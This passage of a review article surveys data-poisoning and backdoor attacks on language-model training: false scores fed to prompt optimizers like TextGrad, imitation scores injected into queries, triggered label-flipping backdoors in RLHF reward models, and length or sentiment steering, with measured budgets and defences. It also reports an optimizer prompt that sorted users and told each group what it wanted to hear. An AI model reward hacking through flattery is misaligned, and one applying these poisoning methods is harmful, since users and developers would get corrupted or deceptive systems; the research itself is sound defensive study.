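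The researchers tested the condition on MountainCar, HalfCheetah and Pendulum, after training a neural network to produce an approximately linear representation of each task. In cases marked as vulnerable, the learner adopted the attacker's policy 97 to 100 per cent of the time. In cases marked as resistant, the attack failed 88 to 93 per cent of the time, so that label did not guarantee safety. Repeated training runs on the same task produced some vulnerable representations and some resistant ones, so a developer could not conclude from one resistant representation that the task itself was safe.

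This characterisation assumes a white-box attacker, who knows the features, rewards and transition probabilities. If even that attacker cannot succeed at low attack cost, a less informed one cannot either, so the resistance result also holds for black-box attackers. For the vulnerability result, which does not carry over automatically, Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues prove a separate theorem for an attacker who must estimate the environment. The total attack cost grows roughly as $T^{3/4}$, where $T$ is the number of episodes, so sixteen times as many episodes would cost about eight times as much. The theorem requires a particular family of learners and several conditions on the data. If the attacker's test fails under those conditions, the environment may still be vulnerable to some other attack.

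### How far the theory reaches language models

The intruder in a scoring service most closely matches the attackers in these proofs. During PPO or GRPO, the intruder could see each prompt and answer as it arrived and return any score. Annotators and users resemble those attackers less.

Preference feedback is usually discrete. In *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025) derived limits on the number of label flips needed to produce a chosen reward model. To do so, they had to assume that an attacker can set the probability that raters prefer an answer to any value between 0 and 1. With eight raters per pair, the share who prefer an answer can change only in steps of one eighth, and with one rater it is either 0 or 1.

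A fixed set of labels can also put a target out of reach. In the log-linear DPO model, the attacker must find flips whose shifts add up to the change required, and the available pairs may contain no such combination. Deciding whether one exists is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast in every case. A simple lower limit on the number of flips is

$$\text{flips}\;\ge\;\frac{\|g^\dagger\|_2-\varepsilon}{2\beta}$$

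where $g^\dagger$ is the gradient of the honest data's loss at the attacker's target, $\varepsilon$ is the error that the attacker will accept, and $2\beta$ is the most that one flip can contribute. This resembles the resistance of linear environments, although it concerns an attacker who wants one particular policy. Someone who merely wants more harmful answers has many acceptable outcomes, and a task with many acceptable outcomes should be easier.

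The timing of the data also differs. Xu and Singh note that their attack is limited to online learning, where data arrives while the agent trains, but preference data often reaches the developer in a finished batch. Sun and colleagues point out that an online attacker has to act before future data exists, whereas an attacker who holds the whole dataset can plan in advance. An outside annotator sees only part of the batch, so cannot plan around the whole dataset, and cannot correct the attack once training begins. The annotator may see the first sign of success when the developer releases the model, perhaps months later and after other training has altered the result.

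Rakhsha and colleagues assume an efficient learner, one that explores well enough to find nearly the best policy for whatever rewards it receives. Of their assumptions, this one fits language models worst. A developer who uses a KL penalty deliberately prevents this kind of learning. In the earlier table, a one-in-a-million answer remained very rare after training on swapped scores, even though those scores made it the best answer. The proofs show that an attacker can in principle succeed without knowing the learner, but their estimates of how much poisoning this takes cannot be applied to a chatbot.

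### What the language-model attackers were given

Evidence about language models therefore has to come from experiments on them and from theory developed for preference labels. The table shows what the attackers in the main studies knew and could change. It includes *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms* (2025) as a contrast, because its attacker can search the preference data for a chosen topic and reverse the labels on matching examples.

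| Study | What the attacker controlled | What the attacker knew |
|---|---|---|
| Rando and Tramèr, 2023 | Prompts and labels in a share of the data | Nothing about the model in the main tests; a clean reward model's scores in one variant |
| Pathmanathan and colleagues, 2024 | Labels, plus a trigger in the prompts for backdoors | Nothing for random choice; a model trained on the clean data for informed choice |
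| *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms*, 2025 | Labels throughout the preference data | The dataset and the topic of each example |
| *LLM Hypnosis*, 2025 | Prompts and ratings in the attacker's own conversations | The model's visible answers, but not its weights |
| Zhao and colleagues, 2025, false scores | Queries and the scores given to the prompt optimizer | How harmful each answer was |
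| Zhao and colleagues, 2025, no access to scores | Queries only | Roughly which requests draw harmful answers |
| Kusaka and colleagues, 2025 | Labels only | The labelled dataset and, in the theory, the reward model's features |
| *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, 2026 | Labels only | The dataset, the features and the training objective |

Attackers without access to the model often had other powers. *LLM Hypnosis* calls its user "black-box", although the user chooses the prompts, which strongly affect what the model will write. One attack by Zhao and colleagues needs no access to the reward model, but it assumes that the attacker controls the queries and knows roughly which ones will produce harmful answers. They argue that anyone could learn this by using a public system. Even in their false-score experiment, the training queries were all harmful requests, which gave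 the optimizer many harmful answers to reward.

Some attacks also work only if certain assumptions hold, whether or not the attacker knows that they do. Rando and Tramèr assume that the developer uses the same prompts to train the reward model and to run PPO, and does not check for hostile labels. If either assumption is wrong, the annotator carrying out the attack could fail and never learn why.

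The attacker in the table with the least knowledge and control flips randomly chosen labels and adds no trigger. Pathmanathan and colleagues tested this on Mistral 7B and found that flipping 50 per cent of the pairs at random had about the same effect as flipping a well-chosen 25 per cent. Reversing half the labels in a harmlessness dataset makes them favour harmful and harmless answers about equally, so an attack of that size does little more than cancel the safety feedback. An attacker with no inside knowledge can succeed with far fewer false labels, but in the experiments that show this, the attacker could also influence the prompts.

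## What happens when a prompt optimizer is given false scores?

Experiments on prompt optimizers come closest to isolating the effect of false scores, because researchers can hold the model and the requests fixed and change only the scores. Zhao and colleagues did this with a set of harmful requests. With genuine helpfulness scores, the model became slightly safer. When they substituted scores that measured harm, the share of harmful test requests it complied with rose from about 7 per cent to as much as 54 per cent. They posted the work in October 2025 and published it at a computational linguistics conference in March 2026.

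### From a score to a new system prompt

Prompt optimizers replace the trial and error of writing instructions by hand. DSPy is a toolkit for building language-model applications, and its guide *Prompt Optimizing with GEPA* describes the procedure. A language model generates variations of the instructions, and the optimizer runs the developer's examples under each variation and keeps the highest-scoring prompts. The guide lists Shopify and Dropbox as users and says that Shopify moved one task from GPT-5 to a small model at about a seventy-fifth of the cost. The scores can come from people or from software. OpenAI's *Prompt optimizer* accepts good-or-bad ratings, written critiques and the results of automatic graders, although OpenAI planned to shut down its Evals platform on 30 November 2026. OpenAI's *Self-Evolving Agents* guide shows developers how to automate the whole loop.

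Zhao and colleagues mainly used an optimizer called TextGrad, which *CPInj* (Liao, Zamanlooy and colleagues, 2026) describes step by step. The model answers a query under the current system prompt, and the answer is evaluated. A language model then comments on how the answer should change to earn a better evaluation. A second call turns that comment into advice about the prompt, and a third writes the new prompt. Liao and colleagues compare this to the chain rule in calculus, which multiplies the prompt's effect on the answer by the answer's effect on the evaluation to find the prompt's effect on the evaluation. TextGrad computes no actual derivatives. It uses a piece of written feedback in place of each factor, and instead of multiplying, a language model reads one piece and writes the next.

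Unlike PPO, a prompt optimizer has no KL penalty to hold the system near its starting point, and one rewrite can change every later answer. The optimizer can also draw conclusions about answers it has never seen, whereas PPO learns about an answer only after the policy writes it. A model that complies with 7 per cent of harmful requests will produce at least one harmful answer in about half of all batches of ten, so some false rewards would arrive early. But even without them, ten refusals with low scores may be enough, because a language model that takes the scores to measure helpfulness could reasonably guess that refusing is the problem and write a prompt that discourages it.

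The optimizer changes only the prompt, so the model's safety training remains in its weights. A new prompt can defeat that training only to the extent that the model puts the prompt's instructions first. A successful attack therefore produces something much like a jailbreak, except that the developer includes it in every conversation.

### The same requests under different scores

Zhao and colleagues took the requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful prompts, and split them at random into 100 for training and 300 for testing. GPT-4.1 both answered the requests and rewrote the system prompt, which began as a one-line instruction to be helpful. TextGrad ran for 50 steps in batches of ten, enough to go through the training requests five times.

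The honest scores came from a 27-billion-parameter reward model that grades helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity separately. Most runs used its helpfulness grade. A different classifier, helped by a few fixed rules, decided whether each test answer was harmful. For the direct attack, the researchers replaced the helpfulness score with a harmfulness score and kept everything else the same, including the instruction to optimize for helpfulness. This corresponds to an intruder who has taken over the whole scoring service. All of the roughly 500 scores were false, and no run tested a smaller share, so the experiment doesn't show how few would have been enough.

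Each change in the table is the highest attack success rate at any step minus the rate under the original prompt. Differences of 0.01 are due to rounding.

| What the attacker controlled | Score given to the optimizer | Initial rate | Highest rate | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries | Helpfulness | 0.07 | 0.05 | −0.02 |
| Queries | A second reward model | 0.08 | 0.24 | +0.16 |
| Queries | Correctness | 0.08 | 0.27 | +0.18 |
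| Queries and scores | Harmfulness | 0.07 | 0.54 | +0.48 |
| Queries and scores, with another optimizer | Harmfulness | 0.08 | 0.53 | +0.45 |
| Queries containing imitation scores | Helpfulness | 0.07 | 0.30 | +0.23 |
| Queries containing imitation scores | Correctness | 0.08 | 0.56 | +0.48 |
| Queries containing imitation scores, a tenth of all queries harmful | Helpfulness | 0.08 | 0.18 | +0.10 |
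| Queries containing imitation scores, with user text marked | Helpfulness | 0.07 | 0.15 | +0.07 |

The first row shows that harmful queries alone did not corrupt the optimizer. Even the worst prompt it produced was safer than the one it started from. After the first batch, the optimizer added an instruction to put safety first, although its only stated goal was helpfulness.

Substituting the harmfulness score raised the number of harmful answers to the 300 test requests from about 21 to about 162. The most harmful prompt from that run included an instruction to disregard the model's safety rules. The second optimizer, Trace, revises prompts quite differently from TextGrad but reached nearly the same peak, so the weakness does not seem specific to one optimizer.

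### Why the honest metric mattered so much

The rate rose by 0.18 in the correctness run even though nobody falsified its scores. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the helpfulness grade partly measures harmlessness, so optimizing for helpfulness also improves safety. A correctness grade depends less on harmlessness. Because a compliant reply to a request for dangerous instructions may contain a correct answer and a refusal does not, the optimizer can raise its score by discouraging refusals. The second reward model, which they chose as a purer measure of helpfulness, gave a similar result.

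Here too, only differences between scores matter, specifically the difference between a refusal's score and a harmful answer's. In these runs, refusals apparently scored higher than harmful answers on helpfulness but not on correctness. An attacker who replaces the helpfulness grade therefore has to overcome a metric that was protecting the model, while for one who replaces the correctness grade, more than a third of the effect (0.18 of 0.48) is already present. Someone who can only submit queries may therefore succeed against one developer and fail against another solely because the developers chose different metrics.

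### Imitating a score inside the query

In the next set of runs, the attacker had no access to the scoring, yet the highest attack success rate still rose by 0.23. Because the optimizer reads queries, answers and scores together as text, someone who writes the queries can include wording that looks like feedback and favours harmful answers. This is closer to prompt injection, in which text supplied as data is treated as an instruction, than to falsifying a reward signal.

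With correctness as the real metric, the same trick raised it by 0.48, as much as full control of the scores did. The peak of 0.56 is slightly above the direct attack's 0.54, but the gap is about six test requests, too few to draw a conclusion from.

In a more realistic run, 90% of the queries came from a mostly benign dataset, and the change fell to 0.10. Zhao and colleagues compare this with the −0.02 in the first row, where every query was harmful. A better comparison would be the same mixture of queries without the imitation scores. The table has no such run, so it is hard to say how much of the 0.10 the attack caused.

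Their defence is to mark where each user's text begins and ends, so that the optimizer can treat a score inside those marks as part of the query. This cut the change from 0.23 to 0.07. The average helpfulness score had fallen to 0.57 under attack and returned to 0.61, the same as in the honest run. The only drawback was some extra text. They suggest that such a fall could warn a developer of an attack, though a drop of 0.04 could easily have another cause, such as a harder batch of queries.

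The marks do not protect against the direct attack, because the false score arrives through the channel meant for scores. Zhao and colleagues propose countering that attack by scoring with several independent metrics and flagging large disagreements, but they did not test this. They also did not test the marks against an attacker who knew about them, so the 0.07 may be optimistic.

### How far the maximum inflates the figures

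Taking the highest of 50 measurements gives an apparent increase even when there is no real effect. If harmless rewording made the rate vary around 7 per cent with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the highest of 50 independent values would be about 3 points (0.03) above the average. That is small compared with the change of 0.48, but it could account for a substantial part of the 0.10 in the mixed run and the 0.07 that remained after the defence.

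The peaks also seem to have been far from typical. In the direct attack with TextGrad, the harmfulness score averaged 0.18, while the attack success rate on the test requests peaked at 0.54. With Trace, the harmfulness score averaged 0.08, no higher than at the start. If those averages cover the whole run, a developer who stopped at a random step would usually have ended up with a much safer prompt than the one at the peak.

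Zhao and colleagues defend the maximum as the cautious choice. A better defence is that many developers keep the prompt with the best score, as DSPy does. When the score measures harm, that prompt is likely to be among the most harmful, so the maximum is a fair guess at what developers would deploy. This argument fails for the imitation attack, where true scores would still decide which prompt to keep.

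Their second measure, the share of steps at which the attack success rate rose, gives weaker support. It was 59 per cent under harmfulness scores and 49 per cent in the honest run, a difference of about five steps out of 50. For the basic imitation attack it was 44 per cent, lower than with no attack. The researchers describe the process as random but report only one figure for each setting, without a margin of error.

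A bigger limitation is that every run but one used only harmful requests, whereas most real applications receive very few. An answer about a delayed parcel would score close to zero for harm under almost any prompt, so a false harmfulness score would give the optimizer little information on ordinary traffic. The direct attack might well be much weaker on such traffic, but Zhao and colleagues did not test this. The October 2025 version also used only one model, an April 2025 release that is now several generations old.

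### What later experiments found

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published an exact replication. The closest study, *When Prompt Optimization Becomes Jailbreaking* (Shamsi, Chekuru and colleagues, 2026), used three other optimizers to search for system prompts that would raise a danger score assigned by GPT-5.1. The study was red-teaming, a deliberate search for safety failures, and did not present the score as a measure of helpfulness. It reported the mean score, on a scale from 0 to 1, instead of the maximum over steps.

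| Model | Mean danger score before | After, across three optimizers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.046 | 0.103 to 0.347 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.090 | 0.477 to 0.792 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.215 | 0.469 to 0.623 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.645 | 0.704 to 0.774 |

All twelve combinations of model and optimizer moved in the same direction, so the earlier result is unlikely to be specific to GPT-4.1 or to taking the maximum. The size of the effect varied widely, and Claude stayed well below the others even at its worst. The same judge set the goal and measured the outcome, so some of the increase may come from prompts that suited the judge. Shamsi and colleagues checked 25 answers by hand and agreed with the judge's scores.

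In *When Feedback Becomes a Backdoor*, Koh, Lee and colleagues (2026) falsified the reference answers that a program uses to compute scores, rather than the scores themselves. Their attacker could contribute tasks containing a trigger and false reference answers, but could not change how the answers were scored. The optimizer edited a file of written instructions for a frozen model and kept a new version only if it scored higher on a separate validation set. GPT-5.6 Luna served as both model and optimizer.

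On short-answer questions, the backdoor formed in all three runs when 30 per cent of the 400 training references were falsified and the validation data was clean. The model gave the attacker's answer to all 200 test questions with the trigger and to none of the 200 without it. In the one run with a matched honest comparison, the backdoored model answered 169 of 200 ordinary questions correctly and the honest version answered 171, so an accuracy test would not have revealed the backdoor.

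The attack failed on spreadsheet tasks. Koh and colleagues falsified a quarter of the 80 training references, but the model produced the attacker's change in none of 120 test cases. Their optimizer had instructions to write general advice and avoid task-specific details, which removed the exact values the backdoor needed. (An earlier test had seemed to succeed, but only because the model could read files from the experiment.) The two settings differed in several other ways, so the contrast does not show that complicated tasks are safer.

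Clean validation data helped in some cases. When 10 of 100 training references were false, the optimizer wrote the attacker's rule but never adopted it. It adopted the rule in three further runs, in which 5, 10 or 20 of the 100 validation references were also false. Each setting was run only once, and in the larger experiment the rule passed clean validation anyway. This may be partly because the optimizer accepts or rejects a group of edits together. Koh and colleagues found that a harmful edit with no effect on ordinary answers could pass because a useful edit in the same group raised the score.

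### Reading and undoing a bad prompt

A developer who discovers a poisoned prompt can restore the old one, and the model will behave as before because its weights never changed. Deleting a single rule from the prompt can be enough, whereas poisoned weights contain no separate rule to delete. When Koh and colleagues deleted the attacker's rule in one of the short-answer runs, the number of responses to the trigger fell from 200 out of 200 to zero, and accuracy on ordinary questions stayed at 174 out of 200.

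The developer still has to notice the problem, but *Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible* (Biddulph et al., 2026) gives some grounds for optimism from three tasks with exploitable scoring. In one task, the score rewarded agreement with users who had trusted the AI in the past, even when their ideas were delusional. The optimizer wrote a procedure for sorting users into believers and sceptics and telling each group what it wanted to hear. In all three tasks, prompts that caused frequent reward hacking usually described the strategy in plain language. Models that had learned to hack through reinforcement learning mentioned their strategy less consistently in their written reasoning.

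Biddulph and colleagues then had a language model remove the exploitative instructions from the prompts. Hacking generally fell and real performance improved, but in a few cases harmless-looking wording that remained still caused some hacking. A prompt may also leave out something that the model was already inclined to do. Their optimizer was responding to a badly designed score, and no attacker was trying to make the resulting prompts inconspicuous.

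Further optimization with accurate scores may not remove the poison from a prompt either. In two of the three short-answer runs by Koh and colleagues, the rule ended up in a section of the file that the optimizer's routine edits could not change. Liao and colleagues studied attackers who submitted prompts instead of scores to a shared optimizer. They found that malicious instructions could survive both the merging of several users' prompts and later rewriting with no attacker involved.

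## What can dishonest annotators do to a reward model?

A prompt optimizer uses false scores directly, but an annotator's false label affects a chatbot only through two rounds of training. First, the reward model is trained on the false label along with thousands of honest ones, and the attack fails unless the reward model then scores some bad answers above good ones. PPO then trains the policy on those scores. The attack can also fail at this stage if the policy rarely produces the overrated answers, or if they receive too little extra reward to shift the policy toward them. In one experiment, corrupting the policy took about ten times as many false labels as corrupting the reward model.

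### How few labels mislead the reward model

That experiment is Rando and Tramèr's 2023 test of a backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests. They used the harmlessness part of Anthropic's public preference data (about 42,500 pairs) and Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. To imitate a dishonest annotator, they added a trigger to the prompts of randomly chosen pairs and reversed the labels. They then tested each reward model on about 2,200 other pairs, both as written and with the trigger added. The table shows how often the reward model gave the higher score to the answer that raters had judged safer.

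| Corrupted pairs | 7B, no trigger | 7B, trigger | 13B, no trigger | 13B, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.1% | 73.3% | 76.6% | 76.3% |
| 0.5% (212 pairs) | 74.5% | 42.5% | 75.0% | 45.1% |
| 1% | 74.6% | 42.3% | 75.8% | 42.0% |
| 3% | 74.1% | 38.2% | 76.4% | 29.5% |
| 4% | 74.0% | 30.4% | 76.0% | 31.4% |
| 5% | 74.4% | 28.2% | 77.0% | 28.7% |
| 10% (4,253 pairs) | 74.1% | 27.2% | 75.2% | 28.4% |

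Without the trigger, accuracy hardly changed at any poisoning rate. The differences of a point or so are about what chance would produce with 2,200 pairs, so a developer who tested the reward model on ordinary data would have seen nothing wrong.

When the trigger was present, 212 false labels, or 0.5 per cent of the pairs, cut the 7B model's accuracy from 73.3 to 42.5 per cent. Reversing all of an honestly trained 7B model's rankings would give an accuracy of about 27 per cent, because that model disagrees with the raters on about 27 per cent of pairs. Corrupting 0.5 per cent of the pairs therefore took the model about two-thirds of the way to complete reversal, and corrupting 5 per cent took it nearly all the way. Rando and Tramèr also found that the reward model misjudged triggered pairs by wider margins as the poisoning rate rose, which accuracy does not measure.

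These 212 labels are few compared with the errors and disagreements already in such data. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39 per cent of the labels in Anthropic's full dataset are noisy. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) found that flipping labels at random, at rates including 30 per cent, left reward models' accuracy largely unaffected. The false labels in the backdoor attack have a greater effect because honest raters don't label any prompts that contain the trigger.

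The attacker's choice of which pairs to corrupt made little difference. Using a clean reward model to choose them did less damage than choosing at random when 0.5 per cent of pairs were corrupted (the poisoned reward model's accuracy was 49.1 per cent, against 42.5 for random choice), but more damage at 3 per cent (29.0 against 38.2). Corrupting conversations on a single harmful topic gave broadly similar results. Six other triggers also worked.

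### Why the policy was harder to corrupt

Rando and Tramèr next ran PPO with the poisoned 7B reward models. They had the resulting policies answer 224 test prompts, with and without the trigger, and scored the answers with an unpoisoned reward model that did not see the trigger. The triggered answers became clearly more harmful only when 5 per cent of the pairs, or about 2,100, were false, and the effect was stronger at 10 per cent. The threshold was the same for the 7B and 13B policies, and average scores on ordinary prompts did not fall noticeably. The researchers compared score distributions and did not report an attack success rate, so 5 per cent is the lowest rate they tested that produced a clear difference.

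They argue that a higher poisoning rate helps the attack at this stage by making the reward model more confident in its reversed rankings and by putting more triggered prompts into PPO. The additional prompts give the policy more chances to earn a high score for a harmful answer.

The second reason holds only if the developer reuses the reward model's training prompts in PPO, as Anthropic's researchers had suggested. With fresh prompts, the trigger would never appear during PPO, so an annotator who had completely corrupted the reward model could still have almost no effect on the chatbot.

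Several variations changed the poisoning rate the attack needed. With 3 per cent of the pairs corrupted, the attack failed after one pass of PPO but worked after two, though less well than at 5 per cent with one pass. Rando and Tramèr infer that the poisoning rate matters more than the number of corrupted prompts the policy trains on, since that number is higher with two passes at 3 per cent than with one at 5 per cent. But the reward model trained at 3 per cent was also less thoroughly reversed than the one trained at 5 per cent, which could explain the weaker result by itself.

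An attacker with a narrower goal also needed to corrupt fewer labels. When the attacker corrupted only conversations about murder, 3 per cent was enough to produce harmful answers on that subject, with limited effect on others. Training the model for helpfulness as well as harmlessness made no difference. Supervised fine-tuning alone did not spread the backdoor to unfamiliar topics, even when 10 per cent of the examples were corrupted.

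It is hard to say how much the reward model contributed, because the researchers, for simplicity, also put the corrupted examples into supervised fine-tuning. The policy may therefore have begun PPO already tending to comply when the trigger appeared. The researchers state that the attack also works with clean fine-tuning data, but they give no figures. Sanderson and colleagues later found that flipping 5 per cent of the pairs had almost no effect on a small model whose fine-tuning data was clean.

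### Changing labels and nothing else

An annotator who can't write prompts can exploit only what the prompts and answers already contain. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023) tested such an attacker on LLaMA-7B in *RLHFPoison*. Their attack, RankPoison, aimed to make a model's answers longer, which would raise costs wherever a provider charges by the token (a word or piece of a word). The attacker flipped 5 per cent of the labels in preference data about harmlessness. The dataset has about 330,000 pairs, so that could mean some 16,500 flips.

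| | Honest labels | Random flips | RankPoison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model scores the longer answer higher | 41.5% | 46.1% | 50.2% |
| Reward model scores the safer answer higher | 69.9% | 69.9% | 69.0% |
| Average length of the policy's answers, in tokens | 63.1 | 73.5 | 85.6 |
| Answers longer than the honest model's | – | 57.1% | 73.1% |
| Harmful answers | 7.4% | 13.7% | 9.9% |

The random flips were also biased towards length, because the researchers drew them only from pairs in which a flip would favour the longer answer, but their effect was still modest. If two policies differ only by chance, each should write the longer answer in about half of the comparisons, so 57.1 per cent is a small effect and 73.1 per cent is a substantial one.

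The relation between the reward model and the policy is nearly the opposite of what Rando and Tramèr found. The reward model trained on honest labels tended to score shorter answers higher, and RankPoison only removed that tendency, yet the policy's answers became 36 per cent longer. The random flips left the reward model's safety accuracy unchanged to the nearest tenth of a point, but the policy's share of harmful answers nearly doubled. Wang and colleagues note this mismatch and leave open whether a more accurate reward model produces a better-behaved policy.

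A 5 per cent budget could also change behaviour that was rare at the start. When the attacker flipped labels to favour exclamation marks, the policy used them in 76.3 per cent of its answers, compared with 1.7 per cent after honest training. The researchers also planted a backdoor without altering any prompts, by using a common feature of real questions as the trigger. The backdoor had some effect even without the trigger. Answers were longer than the honest model's on 70.2 per cent of prompts with the feature and 54.4 per cent of those without it.

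*Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether flipping preference labels could raise or lower a reward model's score for one particular answer. With LLaMA-7B and a harmlessness dataset of 30,000 pairs, flipping 0.3 per cent of the labels, about 90, succeeded every time. It worked even when the goal was to promote the answer that a reward model trained on the original labels scored lowest. Accuracy on other pairs barely fell.

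The researchers then used poisoned reward models to train policies, with a randomly chosen answer as the target. Without an attack, the policy chose that answer less than 1 per cent of the time. It chose it 93 per cent of the time when 1 per cent of the labels were flipped, 93.5 per cent when 3 per cent were flipped, and 99 per cent when 5 per cent were flipped. This is the clearest evidence that corrupting a policy does not take far more poisoning than corrupting a reward model. The 1 per cent rate is only about three times the rate that had worked on the reward model, and a lower rate may also have worked on the policy, since the researchers did not report results for one.

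The result may not extend far beyond this dataset. Wu and colleagues explain that many of its pairs contain identical answers, so a few flips can cover nearly everything that resembles the target. They ran the language-model experiment only once because of its cost. The same kind of attack was usually weaker in the other settings they tried. The best attack on Atari games, for instance, succeeded only about half the time with 5 per cent of the labels flipped.

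### Attackers with more than a ballot

In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) studied an attacker who publishes or contributes to a preference dataset and can write whole pairs. The attacker wanted to make a model mention a named company, organisation or group of people favourably or unfavourably. They tested six names with both sentiments on two datasets, for 24 cases in total. They added 3,500 pairs to one dataset, equal to 1 per cent of the original data, and 2,000 pairs to the other, equal to 4.6 per cent.

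The poisoned reward models scored the attacker's answers above the ones raters had preferred in 80 to 95 per cent of comparisons, averaged over the six names, while their accuracy on ordinary pairs stayed at about 72 per cent. The policy was an 11-billion-parameter model trained with best-of-N instead of PPO. It wrote 32 answers to each prompt, then learned to imitate the one the reward model scored highest. After three rounds, 18 of the 24 attacks had succeeded, meaning that the mentions the attacker wanted had become more common and appeared in at least 10 per cent of answers. In ten of the twelve favourable cases, they appeared in at least 95 per cent of answers, often where the name was irrelevant. Unfavourable mentions were harder to produce.

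Baumgärtner and colleagues also used the corrupted answers in supervised fine-tuning, as Rando and Tramèr had. They used the variation among their cases to estimate what would happen if only the reward model were corrupted. Every attack succeeded if the policy mentioned the name with the attacker's chosen sentiment more than 5.3 per cent of the time before best-of-N began. They conclude that an attack on the reward model alone would probably need a clean policy that already mentioned the name this way about 5 per cent of the time.

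A threshold of roughly this size is plausible. If 5.3 per cent of a policy's answers contain the mention the attacker wants, a batch of 32 answers has an 82 per cent chance of containing at least one, which a poisoned reward model can then select. At 0.1 per cent, the chance is 3 per cent. The threshold is only a rough estimate because it comes from comparing cases in which both stages were poisoned.

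*LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms* studies a dishonest platform that flips labels in a customer's data to undo training against hate speech. A quarter of the 6,192 pairs concerned hate speech, and the platform flipped the labels on between a quarter and all of those, or roughly 6 to 25 per cent of the dataset. When it flipped all of them, accuracy on a general test set fell from 65.7 to 59.1 per cent for one small reward model and from 66.7 to 63.4 per cent for another.

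The policies were versions of GPT-2 with 117 to 762 million parameters. A clean reward model generally gave lower scores to the answers of policies trained on manipulated data, and the scores shifted noticeably even at the smallest budget. But the pattern varied across models, and the largest policy produced lower-quality text with scores near zero when trained with a fully manipulated reward model. The study did not measure how often the policies produced hate speech, so some of the shift could come from lower text quality instead of successful steering.

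### Which of them were score-only?

Wang et al. and Wu et al. tested strictly score-only attackers, who changed labels but not prompts or answers. Rando and Tramèr's annotator also wrote the prompts and put the trigger in them, and the attacker in *Best-of-Venom* wrote the answers too. The dishonest platform changed only labels, but it ran the whole training process and could have changed anything.

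An attacker who can change only labels can still be effective if they can read the whole dataset. In RankPoison and in Wu and colleagues' main tests, the attacker has access to all the preference data. A data vendor or an intruder is more likely to have that access than a single contractor who sees only their assigned comparisons. In robot control and Atari games, Wu and colleagues found that attacks weakened only slowly as the attacker saw less of the data, but they did not report this test for language models. The random flips in Wang and colleagues' experiment are closer to what an outside annotator could do. They had a small effect on length and did more damage to safety, which the attack did not target.

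In theory, one labeller can do much worse. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, consider a group of people who each label an equal share of the data and want the final policy to suit their own preferences. A training method is *strategyproof* if nobody can gain by misreporting. They prove that existing methods for combining diverse preferences are not strategyproof, and that with one of these methods a single dishonest labeller can, in the worst case, make the policy almost arbitrarily bad for the group. In their example, one labeller disagrees strongly with all the others and exaggerates a preference about a feature of the answers that matters to nobody. The others express no preference about that feature, so no labels counteract the exaggeration, much as with labels on triggered prompts.

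Making the method strategyproof can greatly reduce its performance. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that, without further assumptions, any strategyproof method with $k$ labellers may achieve only $1/k$ of the best possible average benefit, or a tenth with ten labellers. These results assume that rewards are linear in a known list of features, and they describe a constructed worst case, which may be far from typical.

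The exaggeration described above works because a labeller can signal a strong preference by choosing the same way almost every time. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) shows, however, that if every labeller is already that consistent, so that a liar can change only the direction of a choice and not its apparent strength, RLHF approaches a strategyproof voting rule. That would remove the incentive to exaggerate but offer little protection against sabotage, because someone who sincerely wants harmful answers could still vote for them.

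### Is the gap real protection?

Rando and Tramèr suggest that RLHF may be inherently robust to small amounts of poisoning, perhaps because it already has to handle frequent disagreement among raters. Pathmanathan and colleagues provide some support for this. They found that DPO, which trains the policy directly on the labels, is more sensitive to poisoning than PPO, so the reward model and PPO seem to reduce the effect of poisoned labels.

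But much of the tenfold difference comes from comparing two different degrees of success. At 0.5 per cent, the 7B reward model's rankings on triggered prompts were worse than chance but only partly reversed. They were almost fully reversed at 4 or 5 per cent, which is about where the policy also changed. If "corrupted" means almost fully reversed in both cases, most of the gap disappears. A small gap remains because the reward model was already over 90 per cent of the way to full reversal at 4 per cent.

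Accuracy is also a poor guide to how a reward model will affect a policy. It measures how many pairs the model ranks correctly, but not the size of the differences between scores, which the optimizer depends on. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, random label flips that left accuracy intact still moved the reward model's predicted preferences toward an even split. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a policy improves slowly when the reward model gives similar scores to most of the policy's current answers, however accurate the rankings are.

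The relevant quantity is the variance of the scores. If a share $p$ of a policy's answers to some prompt are harmful and a poisoned reward model scores them $d$ points above the rest, then

$$\mathrm{Var}(r) = p\,(1-p)\,d^2$$

With a gap of 2 points, the variance is 0.19 if 5 per cent of the answers are harmful, but almost fifty times smaller, at 0.004, if 0.1 per cent are. The same poisoned reward model could therefore change one policy quickly and leave another almost unchanged over the same number of steps.

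This may be why RankPoison needed so little change in the reward model. Any set of answers to a prompt varies in length, so PPO always has some longer ones to reinforce. A model trained to refuse harmful requests produces far fewer harmful answers for PPO to reinforce. The gap probably depends on the attacker's goal and should be widest for behaviour that earlier training has made rare.

Whether an attack succeeds also depends on how long the developer trains. Rando and Tramèr's attack worked at a poisoning rate of 3 per cent once the developer ran a second pass of PPO. Wang and colleagues found that longer PPO training made their models more vulnerable, and in most of the *Best-of-Venom* cases, the mentions the attacker wanted increased with each round of training. A poisoning rate that appears harmless after one pass may therefore take effect with more training.

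Apart from Sanderson and colleagues, who attacked Llama-3 and Qwen3 models, the researchers used models that are now several generations old. None of the attacked models had more than 13 billion parameters. Research on ordinary labelling errors provides further evidence on how reward models affect policies in newer models. *CleanRM* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and LLaMA 3.1-8B with GRPO, using reward models trained on a later version of the harmlessness data Wang and colleagues used, or a closely related dataset. Every method that corrected for noisy labels produced safer policies than training on the uncorrected labels. For Qwen3-8B, one existing method raised the safety score on HarmBench from 0.665 to 0.727, and the study's own method did better still. Errors in a reward model's training data thus still affect the policies trained with it, even when nobody introduced them deliberately.

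## What can ordinary users do with thumbs up and thumbs down?

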